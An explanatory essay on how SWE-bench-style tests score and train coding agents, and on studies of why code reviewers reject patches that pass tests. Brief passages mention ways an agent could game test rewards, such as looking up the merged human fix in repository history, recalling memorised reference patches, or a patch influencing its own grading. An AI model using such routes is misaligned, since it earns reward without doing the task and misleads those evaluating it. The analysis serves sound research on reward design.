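# What unit tests miss about good code, and what this means for training coding agents

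## How tests are used to score and train coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that completes programming tasks by reading, editing and running code over many steps, using the results to choose what to do next. The companies that build these agents score and train them largely by running tests on the code they write. A passing test shows that the code behaves correctly on the inputs someone thought to try. Maintainers of real software projects usually want more than that before they accept a change, because they and others will have to read and modify the code for years.

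Software projects keep their files in a repository, which also stores every earlier version. A programmer who wants to change the software writes a patch, a set of changes to those files. In the usual notation a minus sign marks a line to delete and a plus sign marks a line to add. This one comes from Django, a popular framework for building websites in the programming language Python:

```diff
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
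+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

The pattern determines which usernames a Django site accepts. In Python a dollar sign at the end of a pattern tolerates one trailing line break, so the old version let through names that ended in an invisible character. The new ending does not. (The full patch makes the same substitution in two places.)

The programmer then submits the patch to the project as a pull request, which is a request to merge it into the main code. A maintainer, someone with authority to accept or reject changes, reads the patch, asks questions and often asks for revisions before merging it or turning it down. Programmers call this process code review.

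Many pull requests also contain unit tests. A unit test is a short program that runs part of the code on chosen inputs and checks the result. For the username fault it might look like this:

```python
def test_trailing_newline_is_rejected():
    validator = ASCIIUsernameValidator()
    for name in ["alice\n", "bob\n"]:
        with pytest.raises(ValidationError):
            validator(name)
```

The `\n` stands for a line break, and the fourth line checks that the fifth raises an error. The test fails on the old code, which raises no error, and passes once the patch is applied. Large projects accumulate thousands of such tests and rerun them after changes, mainly to catch fixes that break something elsewhere.

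### From a merged pull request to a training task

A merged pull request contains most of what an automatically graded coding task needs: a problem, the code before the change, a solution that the maintainers accepted, and tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure for turning pull requests into such tasks, and much later work has copied it.

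1. Choose a merged pull request that resolves an issue (a ticket in which someone reports a bug or requests a feature) and that also changes at least one test file. Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, and 11,407 became candidates.
2. Split the change in two. Edits to files with a word such as "test" in their path form the test patch, and all the other edits form the fix patch. The fix patch becomes the reference patch, the human-written solution that the project actually merged. Many papers call it the gold patch.
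3. Restore the repository to its state just before the pull request. The text of the issue becomes the assignment, without anything people wrote after work on the fix had begun, since that could give the solution away.
4. Apply the test patch to the old code and run the tests. Then apply the fix patch as well and run them again. At least one test has to fail the first time and pass the second. Jimenez and colleagues threw out candidates with no such test and candidates that would not install or run. They also threw out tasks whose tests called a function that the fix itself had introduced, because nobody could guess its name from the issue. They kept 2,294 tasks.
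5. Give an agent the old code and the issue, but not the tests. When the agent has finished, apply its patch, run the tests and record pass or fail.

The tests in the last step fall into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the human fix and pass after it, so they check that the agent fixed the fault. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check that the agent broke nothing else. The username example shows why a task needs both. A patch that rejected every username would pass the five-line test above, and only an older test that checks that the site accepts an ordinary name would expose it.

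An agent succeeds only if every test in both groups passes, so a patch that fixes the fault but breaks one old feature gets no credit. In the original SWE-bench, only 40% of tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests. In the other 60%, a single test checks whether the agent has resolved the issue. A median of 51 further tests per task check that existing behaviour still works.

Training tasks are built the same way. Alibaba's Qwen Team describes the process in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Its software separates each pull request into a fix patch and a test patch, restores the old code inside a container (an isolated environment with the right libraries installed) and writes one script that runs the tests. The script must fail on the old code with the test patch applied and pass once the fix patch is added. If either check fails, another agent repairs the script. The script's result then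 serves as the reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A training score that depends only on whether a patch passes a fixed set of tests is a test reward.

A repository's stored history can contain the human fix, which the project has already merged, so an agent could look it up. The Qwen Team therefore deletes the later history and cuts off network access for tasks that do not need it.

### SWE-bench Verified

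The best-known set of such tasks is SWE-bench Verified, a subset of the original SWE-bench. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company hired 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 of the original tasks. For each task, three developers independently judged whether the issue gave enough information and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three raised a serious objection, then selected 500 of those that remained. These tasks come from the same 12 repositories as the original set.

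Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that annotators expected 39% of the tasks to take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, and another 52% to take between 15 minutes and an hour. For the tasks expected to take less than 15 minutes, the reference patch changes five lines on average. Nearly half of all the tasks come from Django, and 87% are bug fixes. A high score therefore means that an agent can make small, clearly described repairs to well-known Python projects. This is useful, but it is a narrow part of programmers' work, which also includes designing new features and reorganising old code.

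The benchmark is now nearly useless for ranking the strongest models. When it appeared in August 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, which leaves almost no room to distinguish between top models. OpenAI had already stopped publishing its results in February 2026. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explains that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the tasks or their reference patches from memory (the username fix is one example), and that faulty tests caused many of the remaining failures. The research group Epoch AI, which still runs the benchmark, marks it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

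OpenAI at first advised other developers to move to SWE-bench Pro, a similar but harder benchmark. It withdrew that advice on July 8, 2026, after its own audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*).

The SWE-bench format has remained in use even as individual benchmarks have lost credibility. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, lists versions for Java and other languages, for issues that include screenshots, and for adding whole features. According to *The Verification Horizon*, tasks in the style of SWE-bench have also become a major source of synthetic training data for coding. Their use in training matters more here because a flawed reward changes the model, rather than just misleading the people who read benchmark results.

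### Learning from the score

Reinforcement learning uses test results to change the model. The model attempts the same task several times, and because it picks its words partly at random, the attempts differ. One may edit the right file, another may edit the wrong one, and a third may find the fault but break something else. The tests score each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. Over many rounds and tasks, the model passes more often. In the basic version of this method, the model gets no reference patch or explanation of what was wrong with a failed attempt, so the score is its only feedback.

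Tests have become the standard source of that score for repairing real repositories. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for programming and recommends running the repository's tests as the primary reward wherever they exist, with other signals only in support.

Tests are appealing in large part because they cost little. Paying experienced engineers to review every attempt in a training run would be impractical, since a run may involve thousands of tasks and each may need many attempts. Tests need a working environment for each task, but programs can now build those too. *SWE-Factory* (2025) presents a pipeline in which a team of agents builds them. Starting from 671 issues in four programming languages and using the small model GPT-4.1-mini, it produced 269 valid tasks at an average of $0.045 each.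 The pipeline failed on the other 60%, but at that price a laboratory can afford many failures. Running the tests also costs money. Masud and colleagues class repository tests as expensive compared with the tests for short programming exercises, and some teams have saved money by using cheaper substitutes. Even so, the expense is very small compared with the cost of an hour of a maintainer's time.

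Test results are also more repeatable than opinions. Two reviewers may disagree about a patch, and one reviewer may change her mind a month later. Masud and colleagues point out that rewards from tools such as test runners are deterministic and do not depend on any model, while a trained evaluator's scores can drift when the evaluator changes. *SWE-Factory* reads pass or fail from the exit code, the number a program returns when it stops. When people checked 2,085 test logs by hand, they agreed with the automatic verdict every time. This shows that a computer can reliably read a test's outcome, but not that the test is a good one. Tests are also not perfectly repeatable in practice. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 Verified tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines, in some cases because a test needs a network connection.

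Test results are also hard to dispute. A failing test identifies a particular input and a wrong result that anyone can reproduce, and the agent cannot change that result with a confident explanation. In tasks like those in SWE-bench, the standard also comes from outside the laboratory, because the tests came with a fix that the project's maintainers had accepted. This helps explain why the Qwen Team says the pass/fail signal is widely regarded as the most reliable reward for such tasks.

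The same paper also says that unit tests "cover only a thin layer of intent", and the username fix is an example. Suppose one agent changes the ending of the pattern, as Django did. Another leaves the pattern alone and adds thirty lines that check the name one character at a time, pastes a copy of them into the other validator, and renames a few unrelated variables. If both patches reject the trailing line break and otherwise preserve existing behaviour, both receive a 1, so training does not favour the first.

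In the original project, the maintainer ran the tests and also read the patch before deciding whether to accept it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that issues and pull requests were made for human collaboration, often with a long exchange between contributors and maintainers, and that the tests were there to validate one specific change. Turning the pull request into a task keeps the tests but removes the maintainer's review. What did maintainers look for when they read patches, and how much of it could tests have detected?

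## Why human reviewers reject patches

Most faults that reviewers find in a patch don't affect what the program does. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified 759 findings from 32 code reviews and put about 75% of them in this group. Nine of the reviews, with 388 findings, took place at a company that makes engineering design software in C and C++. The other 371 findings came from 23 groups of students who reviewed small Java classes for a university course.

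The company kept no detailed record of what its reviewers found, so Mäntylä sat in on the meetings, took notes and recorded the audio. Anything the reviewers agreed fell short of good quality counted as a defect. The researchers then split the defects by their effect. A functional defect may cause a failure when the program runs. An evolvability defect does not change the program's behaviour but makes the code harder to understand, modify or extend, more prone to error, or inconsistent with the project's standards. The researchers classed unclear cases as functional, so these do not inflate the 75%. Excluding false alarms, evolvability defects made up 77% of the total at the company and 85% among the students.

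Mäntylä and Lassenius divide evolvability defects into three classes:

| Class | Typical faults | Share at the company | Share among students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Uninformative names, wrong or missing comments | About a third | Almost half |
| Visual representation | Bad indentation, no blank lines between steps | About 10% | About 10% |
| Structure | Code in the wrong module, functions that nothing calls, a needlessly roundabout method | 55% | 44% |

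Formatting tools can fix most visual faults, but structural faults are harder to deal with. Some are faults of organisation, such as a function that belongs in another module, and a reviewer can often spot these by reading the code under review. Others are poor choices of solution. The code may be tidy and correct, but a simpler method exists, or the programmer has written by hand something that an existing function already does. For example, two parts of a program might sort a list with different algorithms. A search for copied text would miss this duplication because no two lines match. To notice poor choices like these, a reviewer has to know the rest of the system and be able to think of an alternative.

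In both settings, the programmers had tested their code before anyone reviewed it. The company's staff ran quick informal checks, and the students used automatic unit tests. The 75% figure therefore applies to code that has already had some testing, as has any patch that earns a test reward. Reviewers in one earlier study found a larger share of functional defects, probably because the code had passed only a minimal check beforehand. Testing still missed some functional defects, which made up about 20% of the findings at the company and 13% among the students.

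Other studies found proportions similar to those from the one company and one university course, which would be limited evidence on their own. Mäntylä and Lassenius were following up a 2001 paper by Siy and Votta, who classed 60% of the findings from 130 inspection sessions as evolvability defects, 18% as functional defects and 22% as false alarms. Without the false alarms, the share of evolvability defects is again 77%. A report by O'Neill, based on more than 3,000 inspections, puts the share of defects that do not affect execution at 85%, although Mäntylä and Lassenius warn that it describes its methods only vaguely.

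All these figures count what reviewers said or recorded, and programmers sometimes ignore reviewers. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) instead counted what programmers changed, by classifying every difference between the code first submitted and the code finally accepted. Of more than 30 projects that claimed to review every change, only two did. These were ConQAT, a toolkit for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, a program that simulates the motion of molecules. In three samples with more than 1,400 changes in total, 81%, 75% and 69% of the changes affected only maintainability. Edits to comments were the most common type, at about 20%, followed by renaming at about 10%.

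Beller and colleagues also found that patch authors and reviewers dropped between 7% and 35% of review suggestions, depending on the sample. Between 10% and 22% of the changes were not responses to a written comment. ConQAT's developers explained that these were almost always improvements the author decided to make while revising. They appeared only in tasks where a reviewer had also asked for something. So a review can lead to improvements that the reviewer didn't ask for.

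In ConQAT, bug fixes needed fewer changes during review than new features, and small patches needed fewer than large ones. The small bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified are therefore the kind of patch that needs the fewest changes in review.

The 75:25 ratio doesn't measure importance, because a vague variable name and a crash that loses a customer's data each count as one defect. Mäntylä and Lassenius knew of no research linking defect type to severity, and they expected some of the evolvability defects in their sample to be harmless.

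### What poor structure costs later

Customers never see an evolvability defect, but it slows down the programmers who next have to change the code. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite two experiments that measured this effect. Each compared two systems that did the same thing, one of which had a worse structure. In the experiment by Bandi and colleagues, adding a feature to the worse system took 28% longer and fixing errors took 36% longer. In Rombach's, changes in requirements took 36% longer and fixing errors took 28% longer.

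Companies do not build the same product twice for comparison, so researchers who use industrial data must rely on correlations. Banker and colleagues estimated from such data that structure may account for up to 25% of total maintenance costs. Microsoft's Office division budgeted 20% of its development effort for reworking existing code, and a later study of how developers there spent their time put the actual figure at 15%.

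The experiments compared whole systems, so they cannot show how much harm a single bad name or misplaced function does. That harm also depends on how long the software is maintained. If nobody will ever change the code again, evolvability defects do no harm, and Mäntylä and Lassenius say there is little sense in looking for them. But the projects that supply tasks for coding agents are very long-lived. Django, for instance, has been in continuous development since 2005.

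### Reasons for turning a patch down

A reviewer can complain about a patch and still accept it once the author addresses the complaint. *Writing Acceptable Patches* (Tao, Han and Kim, 2014) examined reviewers' comments on 300 randomly chosen patches that reviewers had explicitly marked as rejected. The patches came from two large open-source projects: 162 from Eclipse, a set of programming tools, and 138 from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Rejection in these projects often meant that the programmer should fix the patch and resubmit it. Earlier research had found that programmers resubmitted nearly 40% of Firefox patches at least once.

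The comments yielded 12 reasons. Tao and colleagues then surveyed 246 developers from the two projects and searched earlier papers, which brought the list to 30 reasons in five families:

- Problems with the implementation or solution. The patch does not compile, fails tests, introduces a new bug or fixes only part of the problem. This family also covers patches that work but run slowly, create a security hole or solve the problem in a worse way than the reviewer has in mind.
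- Difficulty of reading or maintaining the code. Names are unclear, documentation is missing or misleading, the patch duplicates existing code or makes unnecessary changes, or it comes without tests.
- A poor match with the project's focus. The code may be fine, but the project does not want the feature.
- Effects on the schedule. The patch arrives too late for the next release, or merging it would hold up other work.
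- Lack of communication or trust. The author does not answer questions, never discussed the idea with the team, or has no track record.

The two most common reasons for rejection in the 300 patches were a suboptimal solution and an incomplete fix, which together made up nearly half of all the reasons recorded. As an example of a suboptimal solution, one Mozilla patch handled a user preference in an elaborate way. The reviewer objected, "I honestly don't want all this complexity for this user pref", and suggested adding a link to another page instead. An Eclipse reviewer found six problems in a single documentation patch, including a page that would not open, a title that was hard to read and an unexplained change to another file.

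In the survey, developers rated on a five-point scale how decisive each of the 12 reasons was. Compilation errors, test failures and new bugs ranked highest. Misleading or inconsistent documentation ranked fourth, while missing documentation was near the bottom. Tao and colleagues suggest that wrong documentation does more damage in the long run because it misleads programmers who later rely on it. Suboptimal solutions, duplication, unnecessary changes and incomplete fixes ranked next, while bad names and coding style violations mattered less.

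Patch size came last, although earlier studies had linked large patches with rejection. One respondent explained that a large patch is fine when the task requires it, but that a patch can also be large because of some other flaw. Tao and colleagues conclude that reviewers reject large patches mainly for whatever made them large, such as edits unrelated to the bug. A reviewer might therefore reject a 40-line patch for a one-line fault but accept a 400-line patch that needs to be that long.

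The developers also rated how hard each reason is to judge, and the more decisive reasons were generally harder. Whether a patch introduces a new bug is both highly decisive and very hard to determine. It is also hard to show that a solution is suboptimal or incomplete, because the reviewer has to think of the better method or the missing case. Compilation errors and test failures are the main exceptions, since they are decisive but easy to establish. They were also rare among the 300 patches, probably because programmers compile and test their work before submitting it, which leaves reviewers mostly with questions that quick automatic checks haven't settled.

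The survey's 115 reviewers were significantly stricter than its 131 patch writers about five reasons for rejecting a patch: test failures, incomplete fixes, new bugs, suboptimal solutions and misleading documentation. (Anyone who both wrote and reviewed patches counted as a reviewer.) The two groups did not differ significantly on names, coding style or missing documentation. Tao and colleagues think that writers may concentrate on whether a patch works, while reviewers also care how well it works.

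Only 13.8% of the developers Tao and colleagues invited completed the survey. Both projects are large and old, with formal review procedures. The ratings are also opinions about review in general, which may differ from how the same people judge a particular patch.

### Pull requests that projects never merge

*An Exploratory Study of the Pull-based Software Development Model* (Gousios, Pinzger and van Deursen, 2014) seems at first to contradict all this. The researchers analysed 166,884 pull requests from 291 GitHub projects, about 85% of which had been merged. They then read 350 of the unmerged pull requests by hand and concluded that only 13% had failed for technical reasons.

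| What happened to the pull request | Share of the 350 |
|---|---|
| Other work overtook it: a better pull request replaced it (18%), it conflicted with work under way (5%) or the project had moved on (4%) | 27% |
| The project did not need it (6%), postponed it (8%) or already had the feature (2%) | 16% |
| It did not follow the procedure for submissions (9%) or failed tests (1%) | 10% |
| The implementation was incorrect, missing or below the project's standards | 13% |
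| The project had in fact merged it | 19% |
| The researchers could find no reason | 15% |

Part of the gap comes from the denominator, because about a third of the 350 pull requests were either successes that the software had misread or cases without a visible reason. Technical reasons account for about 20% of the remaining two thirds. The category boundaries also matter. When a better pull request replaces an older one, Gousios and colleagues treat it as a matter of timing, but Tao and colleagues might well have recorded a suboptimal solution. If all such cases counted as technical, the share would rise to about 47%.

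The larger difference lies in what each team counted. Tao and colleagues counted verdicts on individual versions of a patch, so a patch that failed review and later succeeded in a revised form is in their sample. Gousios and colleagues counted final outcomes. On GitHub, a contributor who receives criticism can add corrections to the same pull request, and if a maintainer then merges it, it counts as a success and the criticism disappears from the statistics. Their own data fit this explanation. Pull requests that drew comments on specific lines of code ended up merged 84% of the time, about the same as the rest. But the merged ones took a median of 45 hours, against 5 hours for those without such comments. (Reviewers may also comment more on difficult changes, which would take longer anyway.)

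Wang, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *Why is my code change abandoned?*, found a similar pattern when they read 1,459 abandoned changes from four projects. About 41% were duplicates of other changes. Another 15% were dropped because the contributor did not respond or nobody wanted to review them, and 10% were slips, such as sending a change to the wrong branch. Only 7.5% were incomplete or wrong. Wang and colleagues report a similar mix of reasons in all four projects, including Eclipse. Tao and colleagues had found a very different mix in Eclipse and Mozilla, so the difference probably has more to do with studying abandoned changes than with the choice of projects.

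*Work Practices and Challenges in Pull-Based Development*, a second paper led by Gousios, shows how much the results depend on the question asked. In April 2014, Gousios, Zaidman and colleagues surveyed 749 integrators, their term for maintainers who handle pull requests. They asked each integrator to pick the top three reasons for rejection from a list taken from the study of 350 pull requests. Poor technical quality was picked by 85% of integrators, failing tests by 55% and breaches of project conventions by 48%. These are shares of integrators, so they do not mean that 85% of rejections are technical. Integrators may also find it easier to remember one patch they read closely and rejected than five that simply became out of date.

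Gousios and Wang both found that pull requests on GitHub typically fail because of poor coordination, mostly because someone else had already made the change or the project did not want it. The evidence from Tao, Beller and Mäntylä is more useful for learning what reviewers dislike in the code itself, because it records objections whether or not the patch was eventually merged. It is also closer to an agent's situation in training, where the maintainers are known to have wanted the fix and no other contributor is competing to supply it, which removes most of the coordination problems but leaves the question of the patch's quality.

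Merge rates also reflect who decides on a pull request, which makes them a weaker measure of code quality. In *Pull Request Decisions Explained*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) modelled the outcomes of 3.3 million pull requests from 11,230 GitHub projects, using 95 possible influences. The most important was whether the same person submitted the pull request and decided on it. Two projects with equally good code could therefore have different merge rates just because members of one decide on their own pull requests more often.

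### What integrators look for

In the 2014 survey, 324 integrators also described in their own words what they consider when deciding whether to accept a contribution. Code quality and code style came up most, followed by whether the change suits the project's goals and technical design. One integrator looked for a "lack of hacks and workarounds". When asked separately how they judge quality, others mentioned clear documentation, understandable code and small changes. One of them asked, "Is the diff [the list of changed lines] minimal?"

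Integrators also said they value tests in a pull request, and in the survey by Tao and colleagues, nine of the developers who added their own reasons called a patch without tests unacceptable. Yet in the GitHub data, pull requests that changed test code were merged at about the same rate as others. People's stated standards are evidence of what they care about, but do not reliably predict what they will merge.

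About 75% of the projects used continuous integration, which runs the tests automatically whenever someone submits a change. Only 15% used tools that measure code quality, and 18% used reports on how much of the code the tests run. For everything else the integrators read the code, and one of them, when asked about tools, replied, "My brain is a powerful testing environment".

### Changes that only improve the code

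Refactoring means rewriting code to improve its structure without changing what it does. Because a refactoring doesn't fix bugs or add features, the debate over whether to accept it is largely about quality. In *Why Do Developers Reject Refactorings in Open-Source Projects?*, Pantiuchina, Lin and colleagues (2022) read 951 closed pull requests with "refactor" in the title. They discarded those that were irrelevant, had been merged or gave no clear reason for rejection, which left 330 from 207 Java projects. They also surveyed 267 developers.

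The largest group, 99 pull requests, made the software worse in some way, for example by breaking other programs that relied on it, slowing it down or making the code harder to read. Another 47 contained poor design or implementation decisions. Reviewers thought 39 were too risky or had no clear benefit, and 35 were too large, mixed unrelated changes or had similar problems with size and content.

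Reviewers may also reject a patch because it is risky, a reason that rarely appears in studies of ordinary patches. Even a well-made refactoring can introduce a bug, so reviewers who see only a modest gain may prefer to leave working code alone. The reviewers of Universal Media Server, a program for streaming films and music, thought it "better to have stable code that is poorly-written" than to risk making it unstable.

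Reviewers rejected several patches for reasons that the contributor could hardly have found in the code. A contributor to Apache Eagle, a program that analyses activity logs, replaced low-level text handling with regular expressions to make it more readable. The reviewer refused because the existing version ran more than ten times faster, and large volumes of logs had already caused problems in real use. In ExoMedia, an Android media library, a refactoring was pointless because the maintainers were about to move that code to another programming language. In Spoon, a tool for analysing Java programs, a contributor followed a standard style rule by marking certain classes so that nobody could extend them. The change would have broken the programs of users who were already extending those classes.

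Other cases were matters of taste. Another contributor to Spoon merged two conditions into one shorter statement, and the developer who wrote the original code replied that he had written the longer version because he found it more readable. The maintainer of JITWatch, a tool for Java programmers, turned down a pull request because a refactoring tool had generated it, and suggested that the contributor pick an open issue instead. The maintainer wanted a person who could explain why the change was worth making, and Pantiuchina and colleagues note that its quality was not the problem.

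Pantiuchina and colleagues did not examine accepted refactorings, and Tao and colleagues read only rejected patches, so neither study shows how often reviewers accept code with the same faults. An earlier study suggests that this gap matters. Lenarduzzi and colleagues used automatic tools to look for style violations and signs of poor design in pull requests, and found that the problems flagged made no difference to acceptance. Pantiuchina and colleagues, by contrast, found reviewers explicitly rejecting changes for poor quality and for breaking coding standards. They suggest that the tools in the earlier study flagged many violations that developers did not care about.

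## Which reasons for rejection a test can detect

A test checks what the patched program does on a chosen input, not how the code is written. Two patches that make the program behave the same way on every tested input therefore get the same reward, however different their code is. In symbols, let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the tested inputs, and let P(x) be what the program does with input x after patch P. If Q(xᵢ) = P(xᵢ) for every i, then patches P and Q get the same reward.

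A functional defect makes the program misbehave on at least one input, so a test with that input can expose it, and someone can add that test if it's missing. An evolvability defect doesn't change the program's behaviour on any input, so adding more behavioural tests won't reveal it.

Tests can miss even functional defects if they don't check the right thing. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a test can run a changed line without checking the result that the line affects. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which presents a method for strengthening SWE-bench's tests, distinguishes tests that never reach the code a patch affects from tests that reach it but accept an answer that is only superficially right. Better tests can correct both weaknesses.

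The argument has exceptions, because a test can check more than a program's output. It can measure speed. Tao and colleagues describe an Eclipse bug involving spell checking, for which the project accepted both a fix and a performance test. A test can also check an interface, for example that a function takes exactly three arguments. It can even read a source file and fail if any function is longer than 50 lines, although that is really static analysis, the automatic inspection of code without running it. But benchmark tests mostly check output. According to *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026), a patch can pass SWE-bench's tests despite unnecessary complexity, duplicated logic or higher resource use.

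The argument also assumes that the patch cannot affect the grading. Wu and colleagues describe an early program-repair benchmark that used the patched PHP interpreter to help grade the interpreter's own tests.

### Sorting the twelve reasons

Tao and colleagues read 300 rejected patches, which allow a rough estimate of what share of reviewers' objections tests cannot detect. The table takes the shares of the 12 reasons from their paper and sorts the reasons by the simplest method that could detect each one, though the sorting is not from the paper.

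| What could detect it | Reasons and their shares | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The existing tests, or the attempt to run them | Test failures 5.5%, compilation errors 1.9% | 7.4% |
| Better tests | Incomplete fix 22.3%, new bugs 4.1% | 26.4% |
| Static analysis | Coding style 9.7%, duplication 1.6%, patch too large 0.3% | 11.6% |
| Judgement | Suboptimal solution 24.6%, unnecessary changes 11.9%, bad naming 6.3%, misleading documentation 6.1%, missing documentation 5.7% | 54.6% |

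The last two rows, about 66% of the reasons, are not failures of function. (One patch can have several reasons, so this is not a share of patches.)

Several reasons could go in a different row. A suboptimal solution may just be slow, and a speed test could catch that, so the share for judgement is somewhat too high. But the example of duplication that Tao and colleagues give is a pair of methods that do almost the same thing under different names, which a search for copied text could easily miss. A tool can detect that a function has no comment, but in the example of missing documentation, the reviewer wanted the description of an Eclipse class to mention that it uses non-saturated colours unless the programmer changes a setting, and no simple rule would have caught that omission.

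Tools can enforce naming conventions such as capitalization, but recognizing some bad names requires understanding what the function does. For example, an Eclipse reviewer objected to the name `getActiveEditor` because the function worked with any editor, active or not.

Even when a test fails, a reviewer may have to judge whether the code or the test should change. One patch made about 20 tests fail, and its reviewer wrote that the patch had either broken something or altered the expected behaviour, in which case the tests needed updating.

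The missing test would be easier to write for some reasons in the second row than for others. One Eclipse patch stopped a crash but left a stray quotation mark at the end of some text when the input was ordinary, which a single test would have caught. Incomplete fixes are often harder to test for, because someone first has to think of the case that the patch leaves out.

The results of static analysis depend heavily on whether the tool is configured with the project's own rules. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted 31 defects in pull requests. Nine widely used free tools, run with standard settings, found 8 of them. A checker that the researchers had configured with each project's rules found the other 23. Those rules covered the types of defect they had planted, so the result shows the value of having the rules, not that the checker is better in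 general.

In *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?*, Mehrpour and LaToza (2023) restated each issue raised by a reviewer as the violation of a rule, then considered which kinds of static analysis tool might in principle be able to check that rule. Style checkers could potentially detect 25% of the defects, and so could tools that search for patterns in the grammatical structure of code, so the two kinds together could detect at most half. Mehrpour and LaToza suggest that detecting the defects that traditional tools can't might require tools that "simulate human judgements about code".

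The top row of the table is small partly because most patches have passed some testing before reviewers see them. Tao and colleagues expect almost no rejections for compilation errors in projects that use the Gerrit review system, which can build each patch before a person sees it. An agent's raw attempts in training have passed no such filter, so the table is a better guide to attempts that earn the reward. Without the top row, 59% of the remaining reasons need judgement, and static analysis can detect another 13%. Together these make up about 71%, close to the 75% that Mäntylä and Lassenius found. Agents may make different mistakes from the people who wrote patches for Eclipse and Mozilla between 2001 and 2011.

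Some reasons for rejecting a patch lie outside the patch itself. Of the 30 reasons in the longer list by Tao and colleagues, eight concern the project's focus, its schedule or the people involved. For example, Kling (2026), the founder of Ladybird, a web browser in development, asked contributors in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* to coordinate with the team before translating any of the browser into another programming language, so that nobody would waste time on work the project couldn't merge. A few months later, he said that the people who introduce changes must be those who decide that the changes belong in the project and "who will answer for the consequences" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Under that rule, whether a patch is acceptable depends partly on who submits it, which a more careful reading of the code would not reveal.

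### One task in detail

The August 2025 *Research Update* from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, includes a human patch and an agent's patch for the same task. The task comes from stdlib, a large library of JavaScript functions, and the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The assignment was to write a function that returns part of a text, counting characters as a reader sees them. Computers store some of these visible characters, known as grapheme clusters, as several units. For example, the family-of-four emoji consists of four people and three invisible joining characters, and JavaScript's built-in slicing function can split it. The new function, `sliceGraphemeClusters( str, start, end )`, has to keep it whole. For the text "hello" with a start of 0 and an end of 3, it should return "hel".

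The human pull request came with 26 checks. Of these, 24 compare the returned text with the expected text, for inputs such as an empty text, negative positions (which count from the end), Hindi and Chinese words, and emoji with different skin tones. The other two concern the interface: the file must export a function, and the function must take three arguments. The agent did not see the checks, and its code passed them all. The two versions go through much the same steps:

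| Step | Human code | Agent's code | Could the 26 checks register the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the arguments | Has no such step | Raises an error unless it receives a text and two whole numbers | No, because they supply only valid arguments |
| Count the characters | Calls `numGraphemeClusters`, which the library already has | Defines a new function, `findAllBreaks`, and counts from its results | No |
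| Handle an empty text | Returns an empty text at once | Includes a special case that never applies, then gets the right answer further down | No |
| Convert negative positions | Uses `max` to stop at zero | Uses a second condition inside the first | No |
| Build the result | Copies the wanted characters one at a time | Cuts the whole piece out in one step | No, though a speed test might |

Without its comment, the special case for an empty text looks like this:

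```javascript
count = breaks.length + 1;

if ( count === 0 ) {
	return '';
}
```

A list cannot have fewer than zero entries, so `count` is always at least 1 and the program never reaches the `return`. A reviewer might well ask the author to delete these lines, but no test of the function's output can fail because of them.

The two versions behave identically for valid arguments but can differ for invalid ones, so METR is not quite right to call them functionally identical and the agent's argument checks redundant. If someone asked for the part of "hello" from position 1.5 to position 3, the human version would return "l" and the agent's would raise an error. A 27th check could detect this difference, if the maintainers cared about it. The last row of the table may favour the agent, because its code goes through the text once and remembers where each character ends, while the human version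 counts the characters first and then goes through the text again.

The interface check could have caught a different mistake. If the agent had given `end` a default value, JavaScript would have counted only two arguments, and the check would have failed. That failure would have been fair, because the issue asked for all three arguments to be required.

METR had its own reviewers score the agent's whole pull request, which also included code and files beyond this function. They found no problem with the core functionality, but they found problems in each of the other four categories: test coverage, documentation, formatting, and general code quality. They also mention that the agent's version is more verbose and does not use the existing `numGraphemeClusters`. They estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to make the pull request fit to merge, although METR describes its time estimates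 as very rough, and none of the reviewers had written the original pull requests. A test reward based on the 26 checks would give both versions a 1.

Another stdlib task in the same appendix was to write `forEach`, a function that runs a given piece of code on every element of a list. The agent's version returns the list afterwards, while the human version returns nothing. Unlike the human version, the agent's also skips empty positions in some list-like objects. None of the six tests checks either difference, and METR's reviewer could not tell from the issue which behaviour was right. A test that required the function to return nothing would therefore have failed a reasonable patch.

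### Tests that reject valid patches

Decisions of this kind are quite common in SWE-bench's tests. In February 2026, OpenAI explained why it had stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified and reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82, which means at least 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty.

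In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. OpenAI calls these narrow tests. One task is to make Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, produce diagrams that show the types programmers have written down for their variables. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the human author created for the fix and that the issue doesn't mention. If an agent solves the problem without a function of that name, the test file crashes as it loads. SWE-bench's creators had tried to filter out such tasks but missed this one.

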